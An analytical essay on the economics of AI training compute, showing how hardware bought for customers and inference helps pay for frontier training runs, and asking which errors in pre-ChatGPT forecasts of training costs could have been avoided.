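The share prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI, describes computing capacity shared between training and a customer (quoted in Willison, 2026). In May 2026 SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II, one of its two large data centres near Memphis. It had also agreed to rent capacity at both sites to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, after which SpaceX could use the chips for its own models.

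Anthropic shares its chips between jobs too. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company has built software that assigns jobs to chips designed by four makers, across several cloud companies. The software took years of investment, so sharing a fleet well isn't easy.

Suppose a cloud company spends $16 billion on AI computers, to serve its own users and to rent out, and expects them to last four years. It uses a quarter of them for three months to train a model. That quarter cost $4 billion, and three months is a sixteenth of four years, so the training run's amortised cost is $250 million before electricity. If the company had bought the same computers only for training, the full $16 billion would count as a training cost.

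| What the $4 billion of computers do apart from the run | Cost per run |
|---|---|
| nothing, ever again | $4 billion |
| one similar run in each of the other three years | $1 billion |
| work for customers the rest of the time | $250 million |

A company with a dedicated cluster could also sell it after the run. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues use, the company would lose only about $320 million if it found a buyer for $4 billion of used chips. Either way, the run is cheap only if someone else wants the computers afterwards.

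The run costs the company more or less than $250 million, depending on whether customers were waiting for those chips. If they were, the company gives up the rent they would have paid, which would be about $500 million if rental prices are twice amortised costs. If the chips would otherwise have been idle, the run costs the company little more than the electricity.

Training GPT-4.5 probably took between a fifth and a half of OpenAI's chip fleet for several months. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the fleet at the equivalent of 384,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024, up from about 100,000 a year earlier. Steady growth between those dates would mean roughly 200,000 in mid-2024, when OpenAI was probably training GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s.

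### What the early forecasts made of it

When Carey estimated the cost of AlphaGo Zero, he included only part of the $35 million price of its hardware. According to the article he quoted for that price, other DeepMind projects used the hardware too.

He didn't apply the same reasoning to his ceiling. If a three-month run accounts for $20 billion of the cost of hardware that lasts four years, the hardware must have cost $320 billion. No company in 2018 had nearly that much hardware, and none would have bought it for a single experiment. Whether a company could ever do such a run depended much more on how many computers its customers would pay for than on its research budget.

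Lohn and Musser priced training at cloud rates. A cloud company can rent out a chip by the hour only because it expects other customers to rent it before and after, so its rates already assume that customers share the chip's cost. But Lohn and Musser compared their estimates with the costs of Apollo and the search for the Higgs boson, which had no paying customers to cover part of the expense. They also treated inference as a lighter task that needs fewer or different chips, so they had little reason to ask whether serving users might justify buying enough chips for training.

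Processing a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference, because training also involves working backwards through the model to adjust it. But the total compute used for inference depends on how many tokens users want. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* starts from a remark by Sam Altman that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers were training models on around 10 trillion tokens, which took as much compute as 30 trillion tokens of inference. By that rough count, a year of serving users took about as much compute as training a model.

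OpenAI had already pointed out in 2018 that inference took most neural-network compute, but none of the low forecasts built on it.

### Where the compute goes

The most detailed breakdown of a leading developer's compute costs is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. Documents that OpenAI showed investors that September put the year's costs at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024, bringing the total to $6.8 billion instead of the $5.8 billion in the documents.

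Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion of research and development. It then estimated the final runs separately, using models that OpenAI released or announced up to March 2025 to allow for the delay between training and release. The result was about $500 million. On these figures, OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went roughly:

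- 7 percent to the final runs of released models
- 66 percent to experiments, unreleased models and other research
- 27 percent to inference

The documents' figures for the last quarter are projections, and some of the training estimates are very uncertain. The range for Sora Turbo, a video model, spans a factor of a hundred. This uncertainty matters less because GPT-4.5 alone accounts for most of the $500 million. The inference figure looks reasonable, since it would leave OpenAI with about half of its $3.7 billion revenue after paying for the computers that served customers. That figure excludes Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

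By 2025 inference had grown to between 40 and 50 percent of OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on compute that year, about half of it for research and development, while another Epoch AI estimate puts inference at about 40 percent of the compute. The leaked accounts are consistent with this. TechSpot reports that $10.6 billion of OpenAI's research expense went to Microsoft, and that the direct cost of serving customers was $7.5 billion. If all the research money paid to Microsoft bought compute, and all the direct cost was inference, then research took nearly 60 percent of the combined spending and inference just over 40 percent.

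Final training runs are also a small part of research compute spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their research compute when they sold shares in Hong Kong. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the cost of these runs by dividing the calculations behind each released model by the number a chip achieves in an hour, then multiplying the chip-hours by a rental price. The runs came to 22.6 percent of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI.

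MiniMax's higher figure depends on one video model, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without that model's family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent. Denain and Wu also point out that these are shares of spending, not of calculations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of calculations than of spending.

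Epoch AI's data on five leading developers is the best evidence for the size of whole fleets. Epoch AI counts chips in H100 equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations each chip can do per second.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 million | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
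| Google DeepMind | 0.42 million | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 0.21 million | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 million | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | estimated share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.20 million | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | SpaceX's statements about Colossus |

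The OpenAI estimate is fairly reliable, because a separate calculation from its cloud spending gives 1.64 million. The Anthropic estimate comes from a rival's memo, though it fits what is known about the sites Anthropic uses. The figures for DeepMind and Meta are partly guesswork. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, but some of that runs DeepMind's own models for business customers. Meta doesn't publish how its compute is split between its AI laboratory and the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

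The five central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but some weren't yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The five developers' share would be 38 percent with the three-month delay and about 51 percent with the six-month delay. Longer delays would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta, so Epoch AI's conclusion that the five probably used less than half still looks right.

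The other half ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, freely downloadable models, and AI for images, biology and robotics, among other things. Most of those buyers had no interest in training a record-breaking model, but their orders helped pay for the chip designs, factories and data centres that the leading developers also depend on.

### Why training and inference might cost about the same

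Epoch AI argues that the rough match between training and inference in Altman's figures is more than a coincidence. A developer can often get the same performance either by training a small model on more data, so that it takes little compute to run, or by training less and using more compute on each request. For instance, the model can write out its reasoning, or produce several answers and choose the best.

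As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI supposes that using ten times more compute for training cuts the compute needed for inference by a factor of ten. If a developer using 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference raised training to 10 units, inference would fall to 10 and the total would drop from 101 to 20. Under this rule, the product of training and inference compute stays constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal.

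The trade-off needn't be one for one. If a developer can save α factors of ten in inference by adding β factors of ten in training, the cheapest split is:

share for training = α ÷ (α + β)

If using ten times more compute for training cut the compute needed for inference by a factor of a hundred, for example, α would be 2 and β would be 1, and the developer should use two thirds of its compute for training. For the developer to use ten times as much compute for one as for the other, α and β would also have to differ by a factor of ten.

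The formula also gives developers a reason to spend more on training as they gain customers. Suppose the one-for-one rule holds and usage rises tenfold while the quality that users expect stays the same. With the same model, inference would cost ten times as much. The developer can minimize its total cost by spending about 3.2 times as much on training (the square root of ten), so that inference also costs only about 3.2 times as much. A developer with more users can therefore justify a more expensive training run even if it doesn't want a better model.

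This argument assumes that the developer knows in advance how much people will use the model, that it can move compute freely between training and inference, and that the trade-off between the two holds near the developer's actual choices. Epoch AI thinks that if the argument fails, the most likely reason is that the known techniques "run out of steam", so that no amount of additional training much reduces the compute needed for inference.

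The data fit well if all research counts as training. OpenAI spent nearly three times as much on research as on inference in 2024, and between one and one and a half times as much in 2025. But the techniques apply to training the model that users get, and most research compute goes to experiments. Experiments can reduce the compute needed for inference by finding better algorithms, but there is no evidence that they do so one for one.

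OpenAI's spending fits the argument poorly if only final training runs count. In 2024, it spent almost four times as much on inference as on those runs. The gap was probably wider over the models' whole lives, because OpenAI was still serving many of them the next year, when its inference spending roughly quadrupled. OpenAI may not have foreseen how much people would use its models, or further training may not have made them much cheaper to run. The argument is a good reason to expect training and inference to grow together, but I wouldn't use it to predict the size of a training run.

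### What stops a company from lending more

The chips in a large training run have to exchange results constantly, so they need very fast connections and are usually at one site. Chips that run models for users can work in much smaller groups. So a company with a million chips spread evenly over ten sites can't easily use 250,000 of them in one training run, because the run would need chips from at least three sites.

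Developers have built large clusters with training in mind. In late 2024 Meta built one with 100,000 H100s, about 15 percent of its AI compute, and said it would train leading models there. Epoch AI guesses that Meta wouldn't share such a cluster with its recommendations team. Sharing can be easier when a developer trains on a cluster first and finds customers for it later. xAI probably had all of Colossus 1 to itself until May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent the entire site.

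Demand from customers can also crowd out training. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that the number of tokens the world could serve was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand seemed to be growing about tenfold. Suppose a developer splits its fleet evenly between training and inference, and the fleet triples in a year. Training gets the same amount of compute as the year before if customers need five times as much, and none if they need six times as much.

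Efficiency gains relieve some of this pressure. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Still, scarce chips make training more expensive even for a company that owns them, because it gives up the rent they could earn. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026. If these are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 an hour for each H100 equivalent. At that price, SpaceX would give up about $1.1 billion in rent to repeat Grok 4's training run, more than twice the $490 million that Epoch estimated the original run cost.

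The leading developers could eventually run short of compute to take over from others. Epoch AI illustrates this by supposing that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their fleets every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent within five. After that, their fleets can grow only about as fast as the total, and keeping up the old pace would take far more investment.

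A developer that rents its computers also pays the cloud company's profit margin and can't always decide what the chips do. Epoch AI estimates that Google may pay less than $1 an hour for compute equivalent to an H100, because it designs its own chips and owns its data centres. OpenAI and others were paying around $2 in 2024. That is a big advantage for Google, but much smaller than the tenfold difference Carey guessed in 2018.

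Cloud companies run some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and the developers may be unable to move those chips to research. This could change estimates of the two developers' compute by 10 to 25 percent. Forlini notes that Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers could put their own computing needs first. Anthropic now plans to lease data centres that outside partners manage, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years, and expects having its own capacity to save money in the long term.

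### Is "hidden funding" a fair description?

The claim that computers bought for customers help support training is at least partly fair for Google and Meta. Their cloud and advertising businesses gave them good reasons to buy several million AI chips, and their laboratories probably used about half of the chips in operation. Without those businesses, either company would have had to justify the whole purchase by what its AI models might earn.

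Alphabet does report an expense called "Alphabet-level activities", which it describes as mainly shared AI research. It came to $16.8 billion in 2025, slightly more than Google's entire 2017 research budget, on which Carey partly based his ceiling. Some of that is for legal and other central costs, and much of the AI part pays for staff. But DeepMind's research computing presumably falls under it, so shareholders can see roughly what they are paying for the research. They can't see how much of the $91.4 billion that Alphabet invested that year would also be available for training.

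Research took at least half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and customers' payments covered only 38 percent of the company's total costs. Investors were openly paying for the research, so "hidden funding" is a poor description of OpenAI that year. Anthropic was in much the same position, with most of its compute spending going to research and training. Both companies rent their chips, typically on contracts that last for years, so they also have to pay for any time the chips sit idle.

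Customers still made training runs easier for these two companies to afford. OpenAI could commit to a large fleet of chips in 2024 because it had uses for them before and after training GPT-4.5. The training run cost it perhaps $390 million, but a developer without users would have needed billions of dollars to buy the same cluster, or a cloud company willing to rent it out for a few months and risk not finding another tenant.

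## What signs of the surge were visible before ChatGPT?

By the end of 2020, it was public knowledge that OpenAI wanted billions of dollars, that Microsoft had invested the first billion and built it a supercomputer, and that language models improved predictably with more compute. But most signs over the next two years suggested that no surge was coming. The largest known training runs barely grew, OpenAI hadn't released GPT-4, and in 2022 technology shares fell while interest rates rose. Cotra and Kokotajlo both expected training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, but sooner than they happened.

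### 2019: OpenAI asks for billions

In March 2019 OpenAI, until then a non-profit, set up a company that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) said it would need to invest "billions of dollars in upcoming years" in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers. Even if each of its roughly 100 employees earned $1 million a year, their pay would total only $500 million over five years, so unless the staff grew very quickly, most of the money had to be for computing. Carey had put the cost of the largest experiment of the time at about $10 million. A reader could infer that one laboratory planned to spend on a much larger scale, but not that it would raise the money.

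OpenAI's first investors were also willing to pay for computers without any prospect of early sales. The company said it was working on technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as a person. It capped these investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, so ignoring the wait, an investor needed only a 1 percent chance of the full payout to break even on average.

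Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, becoming its exclusive cloud provider and preferred partner for selling its technology (OpenAI, 2019). Bass (2019) pointed out in *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk’s OpenAI* that Microsoft was gaining a prominent cloud customer. The Irish Times noted in *Microsoft invests $1bn in effort to replicate human brain* that much of the money would go back to Microsoft to pay for computing. In October, Sam Altman said the investment was cash, not cloud credits (Vanian, 2019, *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*). Kokotajlo later described about half of the investment as compute, which is compatible with Altman's statement because OpenAI had agreed to run its projects only on Microsoft's cloud.

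Pesenti said in December that nobody could afford a nine-figure experiment. Five months earlier, Microsoft had announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI, a tenth of which would pay for a $100 million training run. Altman had also said that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised. For scale, Vanian mentioned United Way, a charity that said it raised $4.6 billion a year.

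There were also good reasons to doubt that the money would keep coming. Ben Recht, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, called OpenAI "this weird Silicon Valley vanity project". Many researchers thought that deep learning alone would never produce general intelligence. Greg Brockman told reporters that OpenAI was about five orders of magnitude away from a neural network the size of the human brain, which implied a computer 100,000 times as powerful. At constant prices, a run 100,000 times as large as AlphaGo Zero's would cost $300 billion, even on Carey's low estimate of $3 million for the original. Microsoft's deal with OpenAI showed that a large company would risk a billion dollars on the idea, but it was still reasonable to expect Microsoft to lose interest long before OpenAI reached its goal.

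### 2020: a formula and a supercomputer

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave developers a technical reason to spend more. They trained many language models of different sizes and measured each model's loss, which is a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text. With enough data and the best model size for the budget, they found:

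loss = (3.1 × 10^8 ÷ compute)^0.05

Compute is measured in petaFLOPS-days. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is an 11 percent reduction. The relationship held over a hundred-million-fold range of compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it weakening at the top of that range, although they noted that it must eventually weaken.

The 2020 paper "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" made large training runs less risky. A developer could train several small models, fit a trend line to their results and estimate how well a much larger model would predict text before paying to train it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released a few months later, had more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study.

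A sceptic could use the same formula to argue for stopping, because halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. The formula also leaves out what a lower loss is worth. Suppose a developer raised its spending on a training run from $5 million to $50 million. The larger run would pay for itself if the better model increased income from $20 million to $100 million, but not if income rose only to $40 million. Nobody had the data to say which was more likely, because almost nobody was selling access to such models yet.

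In May 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI, with 10,000 GPUs and more than 285,000 CPU cores. It ranked among the five most powerful supercomputers publicly disclosed at the time.

A reader could have estimated the cost of a training run on this machine. Microsoft didn't name the GPUs, but Nvidia's V100 was the leading chip at the time. Using all 10,000 for three months comes to 21.6 million chip-hours. Cotra assumed a rental price of about $1 an hour for a V100, according to Hadshar, while Lohn and Musser found a Google list price of $2.48. At those prices, the run would have cost $22 million to $54 million, or about 5 to 12 times as much as GPT-3. The median superforecaster's forecast of $35 million for the end of 2024 falls in the middle of that range, so this machine, which Microsoft announced more than two years before the tournament closed,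 could probably have handled a run that expensive.

Microsoft also explained why the project was worthwhile. It was already using its own large language models in Bing and Office, and it planned to offer similar models and infrastructure to its cloud customers. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, compared the project to Formula 1 racing, whose inventions end up in ordinary cars. This was an early public sign that a cloud company might treat large training runs as a way to improve a product it sold to everyone.

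OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020 and began charging them that autumn. Less than a year earlier, it had said it would rather license its technology than build a product. The change suggested that OpenAI needed income or had found more demand than it expected, but outsiders couldn't see how much customers were paying.

In his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the writer Gwern Branwen made a strong case for further growth, arguing that GPT-3's new abilities came mainly from its size and that much larger models would gain more. But he doubted that Google's laboratories believed in scaling as OpenAI did, which was a reason to expect less competition. In December 2021, DeepMind, one of those laboratories, announced Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

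The cloud companies' accounts gave a less clear sign of the surge. Alphabet's capex nearly doubled in 2018, from $13.2 billion to $25.1 billion. That increase was about twelve times Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, and it showed how quickly a large company could increase its spending. But capex then grew only about 6 percent a year, to $31.5 billion in 2022. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected about $37 billion in 2025, less than half of the actual $91.4 billion.

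### What Cotra made of these signs

In a passage that Hadshar quotes, Cotra concluded in 2020 that several companies could pay "a few hundred million dollars" for a training run with little to show for it beyond promising research. She also expected that if AI kept improving, the largest technology companies would grow considerably as a share of the economy and could therefore borrow more.

She was about right on the amount. GPT-4.5 cost roughly $390 million and Grok 4 about $490 million. But OpenAI earned $3.7 billion in the year it trained GPT-4.5, so by then it had much more to show than promising research.

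GPT-4 is a fairer test of whether companies would spend a few hundred million dollars on research promise alone, because OpenAI probably finished training it in August 2022, before the company had a popular product. The training run's amortised cost was only $40 million. But the hardware cost $800 million, and Microsoft had been willing to supply it on the strength of GPT-3 and some early sales. Cotra's claim is therefore more accurate about what companies would spend on hardware than about the amortised cost of a single training run.

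Her dates were too early. She thought it quite likely that someone would complete an $80 million training run by the end of 2021. No known run came close by then, and GPT-4's training run, eight months later, cost half that amount.

### 2021: the largest runs stop growing

By early 2021 the largest known training runs had barely grown for three years, and returning to the old trend would have taken a run about 100 times as large as GPT-3. This was good evidence against another few years of tenfold growth, but much weaker evidence that developers had reached a spending limit, because OpenAI already had access to a machine that could perform several times GPT-3's training computation in three months.

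Publication also lags behind training. Cotra had warned that there would probably be a considerable delay between the first training run of a given size and the first publication of one. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after training it, and someone looking only at published models during that time would have missed it.

In January 2022, Lohn and Musser noted that GPT-4 had been slow to arrive and that the only major increases in model size since GPT-3 had been Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model that Nvidia helped develop. Megatron-Turing's developers had calculated that a model with a trillion parameters would need 42,000 petaFLOPS-days, nearly twelve times as much compute as GPT-3. Lohn and Musser put the cost of such a model at $19.2 million and calculated that it would still have been a year behind the trend if it had come out in October 2021.

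They then estimated that GPT-4, which they defined as a model 100 times the size of GPT-3, would cost about $200 million. That was five times the amortised cost of the model OpenAI actually built. Anyone waiting for a $200 million model would have taken its absence as a sign of a stall, even though OpenAI was preparing a cheaper one.

There were also technical reasons for caution, because large models no longer fitted on one chip. Each copy of Megatron-Turing took up 280 GPUs, which were slowed down by having to keep passing results to one another. Lohn and Musser thought this was arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and some experts doubted that developers could spread such models over many more chips. This was a serious open question in 2021, but developers later largely solved the problem, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on at least 40,000 chips.

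Some of the best results also needed very little compute. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, trained for a few weeks on 16 of Google's chips, which probably cost tens of thousands of dollars. Lohn and Musser took it as a possible example of a shift towards specialised systems. That shift would have reduced spending only if specialised systems replaced general ones, but AlphaFold can't do the work of a language model.

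### Kokotajlo's scenario

In August 2021, in the middle of this quiet period, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) described each of the next five years in detail. Kokotajlo wrote it as a plausible story rather than a set of confident forecasts, and expected reality to diverge from it quickly. Still, it is one of the few texts from before ChatGPT that gave figures for both the cost of training and the income from it.

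For 2022, he imagined erratic chatbots and wrote that "people are willing to pay for them since it's fun". He cited an estimate that the global chatbot market was worth around $2 billion a year and would grow by about 30 percent annually, but he predicted faster growth. At 30 percent, the market would have reached $5.7 billion in 2025. Consumers probably paid OpenAI alone about $7.8 billion that year.

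His forecast for 2023 had the largest models "costing hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and a whole year". He added, "Revenue is high enough to recoup training costs within a year or so." *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), a later interview with him, says that both things happened, with training costs above $100 million. The cost depends on the measure. The most expensive run of 2023 cost $178 million by the figure that Metaculus used, but GPT-4's amortised cost was only $40 million. The revenue forecast holds up on either measure, because OpenAI was earning about $2 billion a year by the end of 2023. However, recouping the cost of one run doesn't make a company profitable, and OpenAI still depended on investors.

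Kokotajlo's story goes wrong in 2024. He wrote that "we don't see anything substantially bigger", and that companies would spend their money adapting the models they had. He put the largest training run at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used ten times as much. He also expected growth in the number of chatbot users to slow in 2024 because companies would already have reached most of the people who wanted one. ChatGPT's weekly users instead doubled between November 2023 and August 2024, and doubled again by February 2025. He expected the chip shortage to ease, but it got worse.

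Even one of the most optimistic public scenarios of 2021 included a stall, at a few hundred million dollars per training run. Kokotajlo thought that models of that size would already take up much of Nvidia's output and that going further would be hard. He expected willingness to spend to be "a bit less than she [Cotra] expects", and he was right about that. The largest known run in 2025 cost about half of the $1 billion she had forecast.

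He told Collier that he had been looking at Cotra's work and extrapolating the growth in model size, so his agreement with her is weaker evidence than an independent forecast would be. Readers in 2021 could find both texts, but the two drew on much the same data.

Kokotajlo's more distinctive contribution was to ask what people would do with the models. In the interview he describes starting from the available technology and looking for the obvious next step, such as turning a text predictor into a chatbot. That led him to consider products and revenue, which a trendline for training costs leaves out.

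### Two ways to read Codex

In 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, a version of GPT-3 adapted to write code. GitHub, a Microsoft company that stores programmers' code, used Codex in Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021 and in June 2022 began charging individuals $10 a month.

Lohn and Musser thought Codex might explain GPT-4's delay. They wrote that OpenAI "appears to have shifted its attention to adapting GPT-3" for narrower products that could make money, instead of training a bigger model. They expected this shift to continue, from training huge models to fine-tuning them (training them a little more for a particular use).

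That was a sensible interpretation in January 2022. Eighteen months had passed since GPT-3 without a successor, and engineers working on a product can't spend the same hours on a larger model. Fine-tuning also takes far less compute than the original training, so a company that only fine-tuned existing models would need much smaller training runs.

But a product also brings in money for the next model. When OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment in 2019, two years before Codex, it called building a product "the most obvious way to cover costs" but rejected the idea because it would mean "changing our focus". Lohn and Musser emphasised the change of focus and didn't consider that the income might pay for more compute.

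Their own paper contains most of the argument for expecting larger models. They pointed out that developers could spread the cost of one very large model across many applications. At their estimate of $200 million for GPT-4, ten products sharing the model would each need to earn back only $20 million. Cheap fine-tuning makes an expensive general model easier to justify because the developer can adapt it to many uses.

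At Copilot's price of $10 a month, a million programmers would have brought in $120 million a year, enough to cover a $200 million training run in 20 months if serving them cost nothing. In early 2022 nobody knew whether a million programmers would pay, or how much of the money would reach OpenAI. But $120 million a year was large compared with the $4.6 million cost of training GPT-3, and earning it wouldn't have required dramatic economic change.

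Microsoft had already presented larger models and products as parts of one plan. In its 2020 announcement, Microsoft described the supercomputer as a first step towards offering the next generation of very large models to other organisations. The company was promoting its own cloud service, so the announcement deserved some scepticism, but it was direct evidence of what OpenAI's main funder intended.

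Both interpretations were partly wrong. The move into products didn't stop OpenAI from training GPT-4, which it finished within eight months of Lohn and Musser's paper. But investors, rather than early products, had to pay for most of GPT-4, because OpenAI's projected 2022 revenue of less than $30 million wouldn't have covered even the amortised cost of the final training run. Coding tools became a major source of money only years later.

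### 2022: scarce text and dearer money

Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use most of any additional compute to make models larger. By their formulas, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. In March 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and training text should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2 each. DeepMind's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 for each parameter.

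One XPT team concluded that models would stay below about 100 billion parameters and use less compute. The arithmetic doesn't support the second part. Kaplan and colleagues give a rule for training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with 100 billion parameters takes 2 trillion tokens and about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is nearly four times as much compute as GPT-3 used, even though the model is smaller. At GPT-3's price per FLOP, it would cost about $18 million.

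Under DeepMind's rule, a model with ten times as many parameters also needs ten times as much text, so training it takes a hundred times as much compute. A model with a trillion parameters would need 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about 380 times as much as GPT-3. The rule therefore meant that developers could usefully put more compute into a very large model, provided they could find or make enough data, which was uncertain in 2022.

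Raising money was also becoming more expensive. The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 3 percent by October. The technology-heavy Nasdaq share index fell by about 30 percent between January and October.

Higher interest rates matter less for chips than for most large investments, because chips have to earn back their cost quickly. If a set of chips will bring in a steady income for four years, a rise in the interest rate from 2 to 5 percent reduces what an investor would pay for that income today by about 7 percent. For a building that earns a steady income for 30 years, the reduction is 31 percent. The release of newer chips lowers the value of existing ones by far more each year than this rise in rates would.

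Investors in AI developers had more reason to worry. A dollar received in ten years loses a quarter of its present value when interest rates rise from 2 to 5 percent, and OpenAI had told its first backers that it might not know how to earn a return until it had built AGI. Lower share prices also reduced what technology companies could raise by selling shares or borrowing against their value.

Amazon and Meta both cut their capex in 2023, so the downturn was a good basis for forecasting that year. But it was little help in forecasting 2030, one of the dates in the XPT question, because interest rates and share prices can change direction several times in eight years.

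## Which of the errors could have been avoided?

By 2020, forecasters could have avoided treating a research budget as the limit on spending, because Cotra had already based the limit on cash and credit instead. They couldn't reasonably have predicted when a product like ChatGPT would take off or how popular it would be, since OpenAI's own staff didn't. The clearest avoidable mistake of 2022 was giving ranges so narrow that they almost ruled out a successful product.

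### Judging a forecast without hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review of the research, calls this "the inability to recapture the feeling of uncertainty that preceded an event".

The classic experiment is in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students in Israel read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 percent. Another group read, falsely, that the Gurkhas had won, and gave a Gurkha victory 38 percent, compared with 21 percent among those who didn't know the result. Over 24 such comparisons, reading that an outcome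 had happened raised the probability students gave it by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Asking people to answer as if they didn't know the result did not remove the effect.

The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of British officers learning caution at 5.8 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. People can make the same mistake about Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019. It now looks like an obvious sign of the boom, but it would probably look like an expensive experiment if the boom hadn't happened.

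Memory is no more reliable. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their predictions. About three quarters tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Among those who waited three to six months, the share was 84 percent.

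It's therefore better to rely on what people wrote at the time. An error was clearly avoidable if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

- Was the relevant fact public when the forecaster wrote?
- Did the forecast's own question call for it?
- Did anyone at the time use it in writing?

An error that fails only the last test may still be partly avoidable, because forecasters can fail to use an obvious fact. But asking for a written example stops critics from comparing a forecast with one that nobody made. Kokotajlo set a similar challenge in *What 2026 looks like*, telling anyone who later faulted his scenario to produce one of their own from 2021.

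### Five assumptions and their verdicts

| Assumption | Public? | Needed? | Used at the time? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D budgets pay for training | yes | yes | yes, by Cotra | avoidable by 2020 |
| Consumer revenue won't surge | only hints | yes | partly, by Kokotajlo | mostly unavoidable |
| Hyperscalers won't build ahead of demand | partly | yes, for 2030 | one XPT team came close | partly avoidable |
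| Companies won't borrow heavily | yes | only for later years | yes, by Cotra | avoidable, but did little harm |
| Training pays for its own computers | yes | yes, for ceilings | no | partly avoidable |

**R&D budgets.** Carey's error was only partly avoidable. According to a footnote in his post, he checked Google's R&D figure in its annual report. The same report lists the company's cash flow and capital expenditure, so he could have used better numbers in 2018, but nobody had yet published a ceiling based on them. Cotra's 2020 report gave forecasters a worked-out alternative, and at least one XPT team cited it.

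**Consumer revenue.** OpenAI released ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview", according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). Liam Fedus, a research leader at OpenAI, told The Verge that ChatGPT "couldn't even do arithmetic". According to a press account quoted in Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It reached a million users within five days.

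These accounts date from a year or two after the launch, but hindsight normally makes people remember expecting success, so their memory of being surprised is fairly credible. If people who had used the model were wrong by a factor of ten about the following week, outsiders can't be blamed for failing to predict its success months earlier. But outsiders could have considered the possibility, since GitHub was already charging for Copilot and Kokotajlo had described people paying for chatbots.

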